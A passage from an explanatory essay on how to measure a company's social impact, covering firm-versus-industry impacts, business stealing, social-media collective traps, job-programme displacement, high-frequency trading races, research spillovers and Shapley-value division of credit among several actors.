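| Philip Morris | −15.4 | −55.1 | −16.8 | −63.1 |

With equal weights, BMW's individual impact is nearly seven times Hyundai's, but Hyundai has the larger share of the industry's impact. Hyundai's customers can easily find another car they like as much, so they would lose little if only Hyundai closed but a great deal if every carmaker did. For the same reason, firms' shares are much larger than their individual impacts in most industries. The gap is widest where people switch brands readily but would struggle without the product.

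The industry figures are also less certain than the firm figures. People in the survey had to imagine a country where cars or grocery shops cost twice as much, not one without them. Demand at higher prices is inferred from the assumed shape of the demand curve, including demand from the buyers who would pay most and so lose most.

### Profit taken from rivals

Walmart's grocery business has by far the largest positive impact in the study, $151 billion a year with income weights. It is huge, many of its customers are poor, and 65 percent of them would keep shopping there after a 25 percent price rise. With equal weights, the total breaks down as

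143.7 (consumer surplus) + 116.1 (profit) + 8.6 (worker surplus) − 83.0 (rivals' lost profit) − 2.2 (externalities) ≈ 183.2.

If Walmart stopped selling groceries, other grocers would therefore earn $83 billion more a year. Part of a firm's profit comes from serving customers whom its rivals would otherwise have served at a profit, which economists call business stealing. That part is about 72 cents of each dollar of profit for Walmart and 82 cents for Ford. Kia earns $3.5 billion but costs other carmakers $3.9 billion, which is possible because its rivals make more on a typical sale and could raise their prices a little if it left.

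So profit is a poor measure of how much a company adds to the world, especially in a race for a single prize. If the runner-up would have won the same patent a month later, the winner has brought the invention forward by only a month, and almost all of its reward is business stealing.

Commercial ratings of companies' social and environmental performance are almost unrelated to these estimates. Just Capital, which sets its criteria by polling the public, gave Walmart and Starbucks very similar scores, although Allcott and colleagues estimated their impacts at $151 billion and $9 billion. The raters may be measuring something else, such as how well a company is run. But they gave cigarette companies scores similar to those of an ordinary toothpaste maker, until Just Capital decided in 2022 that cigarette companies must always rank in the bottom quarter.

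### Cigarettes

The researchers' hypothetical cigarette company did some good within a harmful industry. But in their main estimates, closing Philip Morris alone would make society better off by about $17 billion a year, and closing Reynolds alone by about $14 billion.

The example holds only if smokers smoke the same amount whatever happens, but the smokers in the survey said they would buy about half as many cigarettes if all cigarettes doubled in price. In the model, therefore, some of Philip Morris's customers cut down or quit when their brand disappears, and their better health outweighs what the rest lose.

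This result depends on two uncertain numbers. The first is the internality, the harm to their own health that smokers ignore. The researchers combined an estimate that each pack does $44.40 of damage to the smoker's health with another that smokers give future costs only 67 percent of the weight they should. On these estimates, smokers ignore a third of the damage, or $14.65 a pack. If the true figure is half that, the average cigarette company's weighted impact could become slightly positive. The second number is smokers' response to price, which is stronger in the survey than in early studies, though some recent studies come closer. People may overstate in a survey how readily they would quit. If smokers actually respond less to price, the real companies are more like the hypothetical one, and closing one of them achieves less.

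If only Philip Morris closed, smokers could switch to another brand, but they couldn't if the whole industry closed. Philip Morris's share of the industry's impact is therefore −$63 billion, almost four times its individual impact.

### Oil

With income weights, the oil companies' impact is strongly positive, even at $190 per ton of carbon dioxide, and is the highest of all the firms per dollar of revenue. With equal weights, the impact of all seven oil companies is negative.

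The calculation uses the supply and demand elasticities of Caldara and colleagues, 0.10 and −0.14. By the study's figures, Exxon produced about 2.7 percent of the world's oil, so its exit would raise the world price by about 2.7 / 0.24 ≈ 11 percent. For the American share of the market, the higher price costs consumers $45.0 billion a year and gains other producers $44.4 billion. With equal weights, these nearly cancel. The remaining terms are Exxon's lost profit of $4.3 billion and a saving of $8.5 billion in climate damage, so the world is slightly better off without Exxon.

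Weighting by income leaves the climate damage at $8.5 billion but reduces the producers' gain to $5.4 billion, because that gain goes mainly to wealthy shareholders. The consumers' loss falls only to $29.7 billion. The verdict on Exxon therefore depends on how much a dollar is worth to a driver compared with a shareholder, which is a moral judgement that price surveys cannot settle.

Doubling the cost of carbon to $380 a ton would reduce Exxon's weighted impact by another $8.5 billion, from $16.4 billion to about $7.9 billion, which is still positive. The study's introduction states that the average oil company's impact turns negative at this price, but it doesn't in the study's own sensitivity test, and the figures for each component agree with the test.

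Oil is also the exception to the rule that industry shares exceed individual impacts. The numbers fit a scenario in which only these seven companies, which supply about an eighth of the world's oil, close while all other producers, including state-owned companies, keep pumping. They do not estimate what the world would lose if it had no oil.

### How firm the numbers are

Airlines and carmakers also stay positive on average when the cost of carbon doubles. Doubling the internality for soda makes little difference, and neither does assuming workers are less willing to change jobs. A more detailed model of the car market, which treats every vehicle model as a separate choice, gives results very close to those of the simpler one.

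Another check is less reassuring than the researchers suggest. They had to assume each market's potential size, including purchases that people now choose not to make. In theory the choice shouldn't matter, and for the giants it hardly does. But over the three values they tried, Hyundai's individual impact with equal weights ranges from $2.1 billion to $5.2 billion, and Frontier and Spirit Airlines go from slightly harmful to slightly beneficial. A supermarket giant still ranks above a small airline, but whether the small airline does good or harm remains uncertain.

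All of this relies on what people say they would do. Their answers partly match other evidence. Firms' market shares in the survey correlate at 0.83 with outside data, and car buyers' implied price sensitivity is within the range of older studies, though below one recent estimate. The researchers also asked some respondents about price increases of 50 and 75 percent, and the modelled demand curves roughly matched the answers. But even accurate answers would measure only what each buyer would lose by going without the product alone, and someone may pay for a product mainly because everybody else has it.

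Spirit Airlines, one of the 74 firms, shut down on 2 May 2026, which allows a partial test of the model. In the model, which describes the airline as it was in 2019, Spirit's exit costs passengers about $0.7 billion a year, gives rivals almost as much in extra profit, and prevents $1.25 billion of climate damage.

Passengers do seem to have lost and rivals to have gained. Within days, a lawyer for Spirit apologised in court to Americans who might be "priced entirely out" of flying, according to The Mining Journal's *Summer travelers who relied on Spirit Airlines may struggle to find budget* (2026). *Frontier Airlines posts surprise profit after prices increase, rivals pull back* (Weaver, 2026) reported that Frontier, another budget airline, made a surprise profit that autumn as fares rose and competition shrank. But fuel had also become more expensive, and *Frontier reports airfare surge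 as jet fuel costs pinch consumers* (Cudahy, 2026) attributed the higher fares to both fuel costs and reduced competition. Without a way to separate these causes, the fares can't show whether the model estimates the size of the loss correctly.

By June, other airlines had rushed into Spirit's old Atlanta routes, although the city still had fewer seats than before (Hurt and Minshew, 2026, *After Spirit exit, other airlines flood into its former Atlanta routes*). Some rivals had therefore changed what they sold within two months, which another of the model's assumptions rules out.

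### What the model leaves out of a race

The study uses a horizon of a few years, when prices have adjusted to a closure but products have not. Large companies differ in how much people would miss them over that period. They look much more alike at shorter or longer horizons, since almost all seem indispensable the day after a closure and almost none do decades later.

How long that middle period lasts depends on the industry. A car factory takes years to build, while an airline can move a plane to a new route in weeks. Suppose a company in a fast race gives its customers $10 billion a year more in value than they could get elsewhere, and its rivals would match the product in six months. Its exit would cost customers about $5 billion. An evaluator who assumed the rivals' products would stay the same for three years would estimate the loss at $30 billion.

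Rivals in a race also respond by changing their pace, which the model leaves out. In the invented race between A, B and C, A alone was worth 10 because it could take its time once the others had gone. If we held A's product fixed as it was during the race, we would be valuing a firm that kept rushing after its rivals had gone. This error would affect the group impacts most, since those are the cases in which the race slows or stops.

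The study also ignores innovation spillovers, the benefits that rivals get from a firm's discoveries. These may be the largest effect a company has in a race, and they could count for or against it. A published safety technique may improve every competitor's product, while a published shortcut may help the most careless competitor catch up. The study leaves out lobbying too, although a company that persuades a legislature to weaken or keep a safety rule affects what all its rivals may sell. It treats fixed costs, such as research and factories, as money already spent, which favours firms in capital-intensive industries, as Allcott and colleagues acknowledged in the 2021 version. A company deciding whether to enter a race has not yet spent that money, so its calculation should include those costs.

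An evaluator of a race can't dismiss the long run as trivial, because who took part can still matter after the competitors' products have become identical. Haste may cause an irreversible accident, or the winner may set a standard that everyone else has to follow. With toothpaste, by contrast, it hardly matters who made it first once competitors make the same product.

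## What do studies find when everyone stops, and not only one?

Asking people one at a time about higher prices, as Allcott and colleagues did, works for cereal, because how much one person enjoys it doesn't depend on who else eats it. It can go wrong for an app that connects people. Someone who quits alone loses touch with the friends who stay, but friends who all quit together can find another way to keep in touch. The sum a user would demand to give up the app may therefore include the harm of being the only one without it, which the app itself causes.

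Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tried to separate that harm from the benefits of TikTok and Instagram. They ran online experiments with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. On average, users wanted to be paid to quit alone, but would have paid to have their whole campus quit with them.

### Three prices for the same app

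The researchers asked students to put a price on deactivating an account for four weeks under three arrangements. In the first, only that student leaves and everyone else at the university stays. This is how economists usually measure what a free app is worth to its users. In the second, the researchers also offer every other participating student money to leave, so the student decides whether to stay on a much emptier platform. In the third, one student, picked at random, decides whether all the participating students leave or all of them stay. The researchers promise to pay the others just enough to make up for what they lose, so the student deciding can consider only his or her own interests.

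The payment rule gave students a reason to answer honestly. A computer drew an offer, and a student who had named a lower price would receive the whole offer and have to deactivate. Naming an inflated price could not raise the payment and might make the student miss a deal they would have liked. When deciding for everyone, students could also show that they would turn down up to $200 to have the app gone.

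For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to users of map apps such as Google Maps, which few people would feel left out for not having. These are the average answers:

| App | Leaving alone | Leaving when others have offers to leave too | Everyone leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | wants $55 | wants $39 | would pay $24 |
| Instagram | wants $47 | wants $37 | would pay $6 |
| Map apps | wants $49 | wants $41 | wants $17 |

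Among TikTok users, 60 percent would have paid to get everyone off the app, themselves included. Among Instagram users, 46 percent would have.

A student can want $55 to leave TikTok and still wish it gone because the two prices start from different baselines. Call a student's wellbeing zero if nobody on campus has the app. Let U be the wellbeing of a user when everyone else uses it too, and N the wellbeing of a non-user when everyone else uses it. A student who leaves alone goes from U to N and loses U − N. If everyone leaves, the student goes from U to 0 and loses U. So

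value of staying while others stay (U − N) = value of the product existing (U) − wellbeing of a non-user (N).

For TikTok, 55 = −24 − N, so N is about −$79. For Instagram, N is about −$53. Economists who measure the value of a free app usually assume that N is zero, which would make the two values equal. If N is very negative, the app looks valuable because being without it is miserable.

The students who did not use the apps provide a rough check on these figures, because N describes their actual situation. Bursztyn and colleagues found that non-users of TikTok would pay $65 on average to get everyone else off it, and non-users of Instagram $39, although only 25 students in the final sample did not use Instagram. Both amounts are somewhat smaller than the calculated ones, which makes sense if the people who least mind being left out are the most likely to stay off an app.

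The $24 that users would pay is part of TikTok's individual impact as a company, because Instagram and the other rivals would still be running. The experiment therefore shows an error that can arise even when only one company disappears. A company's exit takes its product away from all its customers at once, but evaluators usually ask each customer about losing it alone. For TikTok, that question gives a benefit of $55 per user, while the correct question, about everyone losing it together, gives a loss of $24.

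Nobody asked the students what they would pay to be rid of all social media apps at once. Nearly all of them used more than one, so without TikTok they might still have found some of what they disliked about it on Instagram.

### Why leaving together might not last

The same averages give the wellbeing of a typical TikTok user in each of four situations:

| | Others on campus use TikTok | Others on campus have left |
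|---|---|---|
| The student uses it | −$24 | $39 |
| The student does not | −$79 | $0 |

This student is better off using the app whatever the others do, since −24 is better than −79 if they use it and 39 is better than 0 if they don't. But when everyone reasons this way, they all end up at −24, which is worse than the 0 they would get if nobody had the app. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

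So persuading everyone to quit on the same day might not be enough. The first student to come back would gain $39, and each further return would make it harder for the rest to stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students may enjoy having access to new trends when their classmates don't, or may want the app more for information than for contact with people they know. They leave open whether students who quit together would stay off the app after the four weeks.

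Users also disagreed more than the averages suggest. The median TikTok user would have paid $10 to have everyone off the app, but the median Instagram user wanted to be paid $10 for it. Among users who would rather live without the app, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok mentioned the fear of missing out when asked why they still used it. A third of these TikTok users mentioned addiction, which would be a problem even if all their friends had left.

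A company can profit from this situation by making life worse for people who don't buy its product. For example, iPhones show messages from Android phones in green instead of blue, which marks out people who own another phone. Such a feature may raise sales without making the phone better for its owner. In the policy summary *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) argue that their results particularly strengthen the case for regulating such features. An evaluator who measured a company's impact only by what customers would pay to keep the product would count the harm to non-buyers as a benefit.

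The researchers also asked 500 Americans about the pace of new products. Among iPhone owners, 91 percent said they would prefer Apple to release a new model every two years instead of every year. The question was hypothetical, and respondents who favored a slower cycle may not have thought about waiting longer for a better camera. Still, it is closer to a question about a race than the TikTok questions are, because it keeps the company and the product and changes only the speed.

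### How far to trust the students' prices

Students who liked the apps most were probably the least willing to take part. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users agreed to join the study. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who joined. The average for all students is therefore probably higher than the sample's −$6 and may be positive.

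The mass deactivation never happened either. The researchers had told students it would go ahead at any university where they recruited two-thirds of the students, but no university reached that share. Students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of a mass deactivation at 45 percent on average. Those who thought it more likely were no more eager to keep the app, so disbelief alone probably does not explain the negative prices.

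The results for map apps are a more serious reason for doubt. Users wanted $49 to stop alone but only $17 for everyone to stop, a drop of $32, even though few people feel left out for lack of a map. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students may dislike big technology companies or seeing other people on their phones, which would be real reasons to want an app gone. But part of the drop could also come from the question format, since students could give negative answers only when deciding for everyone. If the method lowered every answer by the full $32, the corrected averages would be about +$26 for Instagram and +$8 for TikTok.

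This would change the sign of the result but leave part of the gap between leaving alone and leaving together. Instagram's gap is $53, a statistically significant $21 more than the gap for maps. The researchers also tried an extreme assumption in the other direction, treating every student who would have left alone without being paid as if they would have paid $210 to leave. The average payment students needed to leave alone stayed positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these apps harm people who go without them than that the apps do more harm than good.

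It also doesn't show which of the two apps is worse, because the paid and unpaid answers rank them in opposite orders. When asked with no money involved, 33 percent of TikTok users and 57 percent of Instagram users said they would prefer to live in a world without the app.

### Jobs won from other job seekers

The students had to imagine a campus without an app, but economists studying a job programme in France could create the different situations and compare them. According to J-PAL's *job placement and displacement*, a briefing from a research centre that tests social programmes, 25 to 32 percent of French university graduates had no stable work three years after finishing. In 2007 the Ministry of Labour began paying private agencies to counsel young graduates looking for jobs.

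Researchers could test such a programme by giving counsellors to half the graduates looking for work in a town, chosen by lottery, and seeing whether they find more jobs than the other half. But if the town has only so many vacancies, a graduate with a counsellor may get a job that a graduate without one would otherwise have had. The comparison would then show a benefit even though the town has no more people in work than before.

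Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, dealt with this by randomising in two stages, a method vaccine researchers also use. They first randomly assigned 235 local labour markets, such as cities, to have 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of their eligible job seekers offered help. Then they randomly chose which job seekers in each market would get the offer.

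An invented example shows what the extra draw adds. Suppose these are the shares of young job seekers who find a stable job in two kinds of town:

| | With help | Without help | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns where nobody gets help | | 20% | 20% |
| Towns where half get help | 24% | 18% | 21% |

The programme raised employment by 1 percentage point on average. Compared with job seekers in towns without the programme, those who got help gained 4 points and those who didn't lost 2. Comparing only the two groups within the programme towns gives a gap of 6 points, which makes the programme look better than it was because the losses of people without help widen the gap. The amount people would need to be paid to quit TikTok on their own is inflated in the same way, because it includes compensation for being the only one off it.

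In the trial, Crépon and colleagues found that job seekers assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job after eight months than those who were not. But the gains did not last, and they seem to have come partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who got no help, especially where young graduates competed mainly with other educated workers and where jobs were scarce. Overall, the programme seems to have had very little net benefit.

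The pattern fits the earlier argument about replacement, since an extra good candidate adds little employment where vacancies are few. A counsellor could truthfully tell each client that the help improved their chances, but a ministry that paid to help every client in the country might add almost no employment.

Even a design this careful can miss some displacement. If job seekers commute, a graduate with a counsellor in one city may take a job from someone in a neighbouring city with no programme. That would lower employment in the comparison city and make the programme look better than it is. Comparing only eligible young people would also miss any jobs they took from older workers.

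### A race for millionths of a second

Unlike the students and job seekers, traders on a stock exchange race to be first, and economists have estimated what one of their races costs everybody else.

When the price of American share futures jumps in Chicago, the prices of related assets around the world should move too. For an instant, though, other exchanges still list offers to sell at the old price. Fast trading firms try to buy at those old prices while the people who posted the offers try to cancel them. Most exchanges process messages one at a time, in the order they arrive, so only the first to arrive succeeds. To save millionths of a second, firms have paid for microwave links between cities, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges.

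Ordinary market data record only the winners of these races, because failed attempts don't appear in the list of offers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, instead studied the messages between traders and the exchange, including replies sent to traders who were too late. The London Stock Exchange supplied about 2.2 billion messages covering 43 trading days in 2015, after Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to request them.

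Shares in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, each had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22 percent of trading in these shares, and six firms won 82 percent of the races.

The average race was worth only about £2, but the winnings from all the races came to £42 for every £1 million of shares traded (0.42 basis points). People who post offers expect to lose some of these races, so they protect themselves by keeping a wider gap between the prices at which they buy and sell. Other investors pay that gap when they trade.

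Aquilina and colleagues estimated the saving from ending the races by dividing the winnings by the trading outside races, which gives 0.53 basis points. Investors in that trading paid a little over 3 basis points because of the gap between buying and selling prices. Without races, that cost would fall by about 17 percent.

The estimated sums at stake are about £60 million a year in Britain. Applying the London rate to share trading in the rest of the world gives about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The global figure is rough, because exchanges differ in their rules and in how many other exchanges trade the same shares. It also leaves out futures, currencies and government bonds.

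Much of the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as a race. Ending races would cut the cost of trading by an estimated 7 percent if two messages must arrive within 50 millionths of a second of each other to count as a race, and by 42 percent if they may arrive up to 3 thousandths of a second apart. The wider window includes races between somewhat slower firms, but it may also include traders who were not racing.

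### Why one trader's exit would save little

Suppose six equally fast firms share winnings of £60 million a year, so each expects £10 million. If one firm decides that the business is harmful and leaves, the out-of-date offers are still there, and the remaining five expect £12 million each. Other investors save nothing, so the individual impact on them of the firm that left is about zero, however much the six firms cost them together.

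Real races in the London data seem close to this. When Aquilina and colleagues counted only races in which at least two traders were trying to take the same offer, the number of races fell by about 20 percent and the total cost by about 10 percent. So around 90 percent of the cost arose in races where, if one of these traders had stayed out, another was already trying to take the offer. These figures count separate trading desks of the same firm as separate traders, so removing a whole firm might save a little more. But it might also save less, since some traders who seemed to be alone in trying to take an offer may have had slower rivals who arrived too late to be counted.

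Removing all six leading firms might not end the races either, because the prize comes from the rules of the exchange and would still be available to other traders. The next-fastest traders could take the same out-of-date offers with slower equipment, and the profits would give them a reason to buy faster equipment.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed changing those rules. An exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together in an auction at a single price. A lead of 10 millionths of a second would matter only if the period ended between the two messages, about once in 10,000 races. The rest of the time, traders who wanted the same underpriced share would have to outbid one another, so the seller would get something close to the new price.

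This comes unusually close to removing the pressure to be first while keeping all the actors. The same firms could go on trading the same shares with the same computers, and a regulator would not have to decide which of them was the most harmful. However, the estimated saving of 17 percent was calculated, not observed at an exchange that changed its rules, and it assumes that competition would make the people who post offers pass on everything they saved.

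The $5 billion is the size of the prize, not the value the race destroys. Most of the prize is money that moves from some traders to others, which leaves society as a whole no poorer if every dollar counts equally. Society loses the cables, equipment and skilled engineers' time that firms use up in trying to win. Competition may push that spending towards the size of the prize, because a firm expecting £10 million has reason to spend almost that much on staying fast, but Aquilina and colleagues did not measure the spending.

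### When rivals learn from one another

A faster cable helps its owner beat other traders but gives those traders nothing they can use. Other firms can often learn from a research discovery, though, so ending a research contest could lose benefits that no competitor was counting.

*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) compares two effects that an American company's research has on other companies. Knowledge spillovers help companies that can use its ideas, while business stealing hurts its competitors. A rival can experience both, so simply comparing rivals' profits would show only the two effects combined.

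To separate spillovers from business stealing, Bloom and colleagues measured how similar companies were in technology separately from how similar they were in the products they sold. A maker of hospital scanners and a maker of cameras may use the same science but have no customers in common. If the camera maker does better after the scanner company increases its research, the likely reason is a spillover. Business stealing would show up between companies with the same customers but unrelated technology, when one does worse after the other increases its research.

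Companies in a promising field may also all do more research and grow without helping one another. To separate this from spillovers, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some companies for reasons that had little to do with how promising their field was. They found that spillovers were clearly the larger effect, and that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the company that paid for it. In a 2007 version covering 1980 to 2001, they had also reported spillovers in three high-tech sectors they examined more closely.

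With made-up numbers, suppose a research project earns a company $10 million. It takes $4 million of that from its rivals, and other companies gain $14 million by using what it discovered. The gain to society is

10 − 4 + 14 = $20 million.

A critic who counted the business stealing but not the research spillovers would put the gain at $6 million and might conclude that society would lose little if the project stopped. The estimates by Allcott and colleagues also leave out these spillovers, so they may undervalue companies that do a lot of research.

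The finding does not show that racing is good, because the tax changes altered how much research companies did but not how much they gained from finishing first. Without a race, a company might do as much research and do it more carefully, like the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's study who cared less about publishing first. It might also do much less, if it had spent the money because it hoped to beat its rivals. In that case, ending the race would do more harm than good if the lost spillovers were worth more than the waste it prevented.

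The result is also an average over many companies and kinds of research, and a particular race could be quite different. A company that fears losing its lead has a reason to keep its discoveries secret, which would limit what its rivals can learn. Some discoveries, such as a cheaper way to make a dangerous product, do harm when they spread, and the profits of the companies that use them would not reflect that harm.

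The effect also depends on which company leaves. Bloom and colleagues found that research by smaller companies was worth less to society, because these companies tended to work in technological niches where few others could use their results. Closing a small niche company might therefore have little effect on other researchers, while closing a large one whose methods much of the industry uses could slow down companies that never competed with it.

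## Who deserves the credit or blame when several actors are involved?

If a camera maker and a scanner company create a product that neither could have made alone, crediting each for its individual impact gives them, in total, twice what they achieved together. Two companies that independently made the same discovery might get no credit, because each would have made it without the other.

### Too much credit, and too little

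Counting the same good twice can lead people to choose the wrong projects. Alice and Bob each gave $1,000 to a joint project that needed both gifts and was worth 15 units of good. In the essay *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere supposes that each could instead pay for a separate project worth 10 units. A donor who compares individual impacts counts all 15 units for the joint project, so both donors choose it. Together they do 15 units of good, when the two separate projects would have done 20.

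This happens only if each donor expects the other to fund half of the joint project. If Alice expected Bob to fund a separate project, her half of the joint one would achieve nothing, so she would fund a separate project too. Donors who judge by individual impact need not end up with the worse outcome, but if both plan to fund separate projects, neither can improve the result by switching alone.

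Double counting also makes good works look cheaper than they are. Suppose saving a life takes four actors: a charity, a researcher who evaluates it, a writer who publicises it and a donor. If each spends $5,000, each can truthfully claim to have saved a life for $5,000, but saving another life in the same way would cost $20,000.

The opposite error is to let credit disappear. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time, so if either had never lived, the world would still have had it, and each has an individual impact of about zero. Blame can disappear in the same way. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy a harmful language model and publish it. The first copy does all the damage, 10 million units of it. Each person's individual impact is zero because the nine others would have published the model anyway.

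Dividing each individual impact by the number of people involved would correct the donors' figures, giving them 7.5 units each. It would not correct the figures for Newton and Leibniz, which would remain zero.

### How the Shapley value divides a total

The Shapley value, which Allcott and colleagues used to divide an industry's impact among its firms, avoids both errors. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. For actor i in a group of n, the average contribution over every order of arrival is

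share of i = sum over every S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S with i) − V(S) ].

Here S is any set of the other actors, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of actors in it. The expression n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1, the number of orders in which n actors can arrive. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the actors in S arrive before i, and the second is what i then adds.

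The first donor to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 15, so averaging over both orders gives Alice and Bob 7.5 each. With Newton and Leibniz, the first to arrive adds all of calculus and the second adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. The ten publishers get −1 million each.

Shapley showed that only this formula satisfies four conditions, which *A Measure of Synergy in Coalitions* (2014) restates:

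- The shares add up to the total.
- Two actors who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- An actor who would add nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If the same actors take part in two separate projects, each one's share of the two together is the sum of its shares in each.

Anyone who rejects the Shapley value as a way of dividing credit has to reject at least one of these conditions. The third is hard to dispute. The second is more controversial than it looks, because it ignores effort and intention. A volunteer who works hard and a millionaire who donates out of boredom get the same credit if each would add the same amount to every group.

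### The shares of the three racing firms

In the invented race, the world is worth 10 with A alone and 4 with B or C alone. It is worth −10 with A and one rival, −24 with B and C, and −20 with all three. The three firms can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| A, C, B | 10 | −10 | −20 |
| B, A, C | −14 | 4 | −10 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 4 | −28 |
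| C, A, B | −14 | −10 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 4 | −28 | 4 |
| Total | 0 | −60 | −60 |
| Share (total ÷ 6) | 0 | −10 | −10 |

For example, suppose B arrives first, followed by A and then C. B raises the value from 0 to 4. A's arrival starts a race, which lowers the value by 14, to −10. C lowers it by another 10, to −20.

The shares add up to −20, as they must. A's individual impact of +4 is what A adds when it arrives last, after the other two have already begun to race. The Shapley value averages over all orders of arrival, and A arrives last in only a third of them. A also gets credit for the 10 units it would be worth alone, but its blame for the races it would start by joining a single rival cancels this out.

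The same shares come from splitting each loss equally among the firms that cause it together. A and B would be worth 14 if neither affected the other, but together they are worth −10, so their rivalry costs 24. Each bears 12 of that. A and C also bear 12 each for theirs. The rivalry between B and C costs 32, or 16 each. Adding up the three rivalries overstates the damage of the three-way race by 42, because a firm that is already racing does less extra harm when another rival appears. Each firm therefore gets 14 back:

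A: 10 − 12 − 12 + 14 = 0
B: 4 − 12 − 16 + 14 = −10

C's calculation is the same as B's.

So A gets half the blame for the harm caused by its rivalry with B, even though only A is careful. The formula depends only on the values of the possible worlds. A's care affects its share only by making some of those worlds better, and it makes no difference which firm provoked the other. Someone who thinks a reckless firm deserves more than half the blame for its rivalry with a careful one would have to reject the equal split.

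A negative share is also ambiguous. *Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation* (2026) interprets it as either the actor being a net burden on the group or the group treating the actor unfairly. B could argue for the second interpretation, since it would do 4 units of good if it had no rivals.

### Sempere's case for using shares

Sempere recommends using shares to choose projects as well as to award credit. One advantage is that nobody can gain credit by waiting. Under individual impact, Alice might let Bob pay first, treat his gift as something that would have happened anyway, and claim all 15 units for herself. Similarly, if clinics already exist, a charity that reminds parents to vaccinate their children may claim every extra vaccination. But a government that builds clinics after the charity is ready could also claim them all.

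Sempere puts invented numbers on the vaccination example. An Indian state spends $60 million and vaccinates 3 million people, and then a charity spends $100,000 on reminders and raises the number to 3.5 million. The reminders would be useless without the clinics, so the state and the charity split the credit for the extra 500,000 equally. The state's share is 3.25 million vaccinations, at $18.46 each, and the charity's is 250,000, at 40 cents each. The charity gets only half the credit it might have claimed, but its spending still looks like a very good use of money.

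Shapley shares also account for cases where one actor does what another would have done. Suppose the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets, and the British government would otherwise have bought $500,000 worth. The government instead spends its $500,000 on something half as valuable, so together they do as much good as $1.25 million of nets. The charity's individual impact is $750,000 and the government's is $250,000, which add up to $250,000 less than the total. Their Shapley shares are $875,000 and $375,000, which add up to the full $1.25 million.

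Hiring gives stranger results. Suppose an organisation has one vacancy, filling it would do 100 units of good, and n equally good applicants have nothing else useful to do. The organisation adds 100 units unless it arrives before all the applicants, which happens in one order out of every n + 1. Its share is therefore 100 × n/(n + 1), and the applicants split the rest. With seven applicants, the organisation gets 87.5 units and each applicant about 1.8. (Sempere's figures for seven applicants, 85.7 and 2.4, are actually those for six.)

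The six applicants who don't get the job receive as much credit as the one who does the work, because any of them could have done it. If an evaluator leaves those six out of the calculation, the successful applicant's share rises to 50, as if nobody else could have filled the vacancy.

### Do the best shares give the best total?

Sempere claims that if everyone maximises their Shapley share per dollar, they will together do the most good per dollar. In one example, 20 people can either join a project that needs all of them and is worth 100 units, or each do a separate project worth 10. People who compare individual impact will choose the joint project, because each can count all 100 units as their own. But each person's Shapley share of the joint project is only 5, so people who compare Shapley shares will choose the separate projects, which produce 200 units in total instead of 100.

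The essay supports the general claim with an informal proof, in which each dollar is a separate actor and money goes first to the projects with the highest share per dollar. But a dollar's share in a project depends on which other dollars go there, so donors have no fixed ranking of projects to follow.

A commenter on Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, another post about shares, described a case where the claim fails. Three teams can each try to solve a problem, at a cost of 2 units per team. Each has an independent 50 percent chance of success, and a solution is worth 8 units no matter how many teams find it.

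| Teams that try | Chance of a solution | Expected value | Total cost | Net value | Each team's share of the net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1/3 |

Every share is positive, so if teams join whenever their share is positive, they will all try, and the net value will be 1 instead of 2. A third team that considered its individual impact would stay out, because it would add only 1 unit of value at a cost of 2.

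Vasco Grilo, another commenter, replied that a positive share shows only that trying is better than doing nothing, and that teams should compare their share per dollar with their other options. This helps if the third team has a better option. But if its only alternative is to keep the money, it will still join, because its share of the value is 7/3 for a cost of 2, or about 1.17 units for every unit spent.

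Paying people according to their shares can also make participation unstable. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, studied how a platform such as YouTube might divide a fixed budget among contributors who know their own costs and decide whether to take part. If the platform pays in proportion to Shapley shares, there may be no stable outcome, because no matter who is taking part, someone would do better by joining or leaving. This can happen even when each newcomer adds less than the one before and everyone's costs are tiny compared with the budget.

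If the platform instead pays in proportion to individual impact, a stable outcome always exists as long as each contributor's cost is less than the whole budget. When costs are small, the platform also gets at least about half of the greatest value its budget could have bought. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that no deterministic payment rule that ignores private costs can guarantee more than half.

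The result surprised them because Shapley shares do lead to stable outcomes in many related problems. The result depends on each contribution becoming less valuable as others join. When contributors need one another, as Alice and Bob do, their individual impacts add up to more than the total value they create together, so a platform that paid each of them for their full impact would run out of money.

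### Who counts as one actor?

Treating B and C as a single actor raises A's share from 0 to 7, even though nothing else has changed. There are then only two orders. A adds 10 if it arrives first and −20 − (−24) = 4 if it arrives second, so its average is 7. The combined share of B and C falls from −20 to −27.

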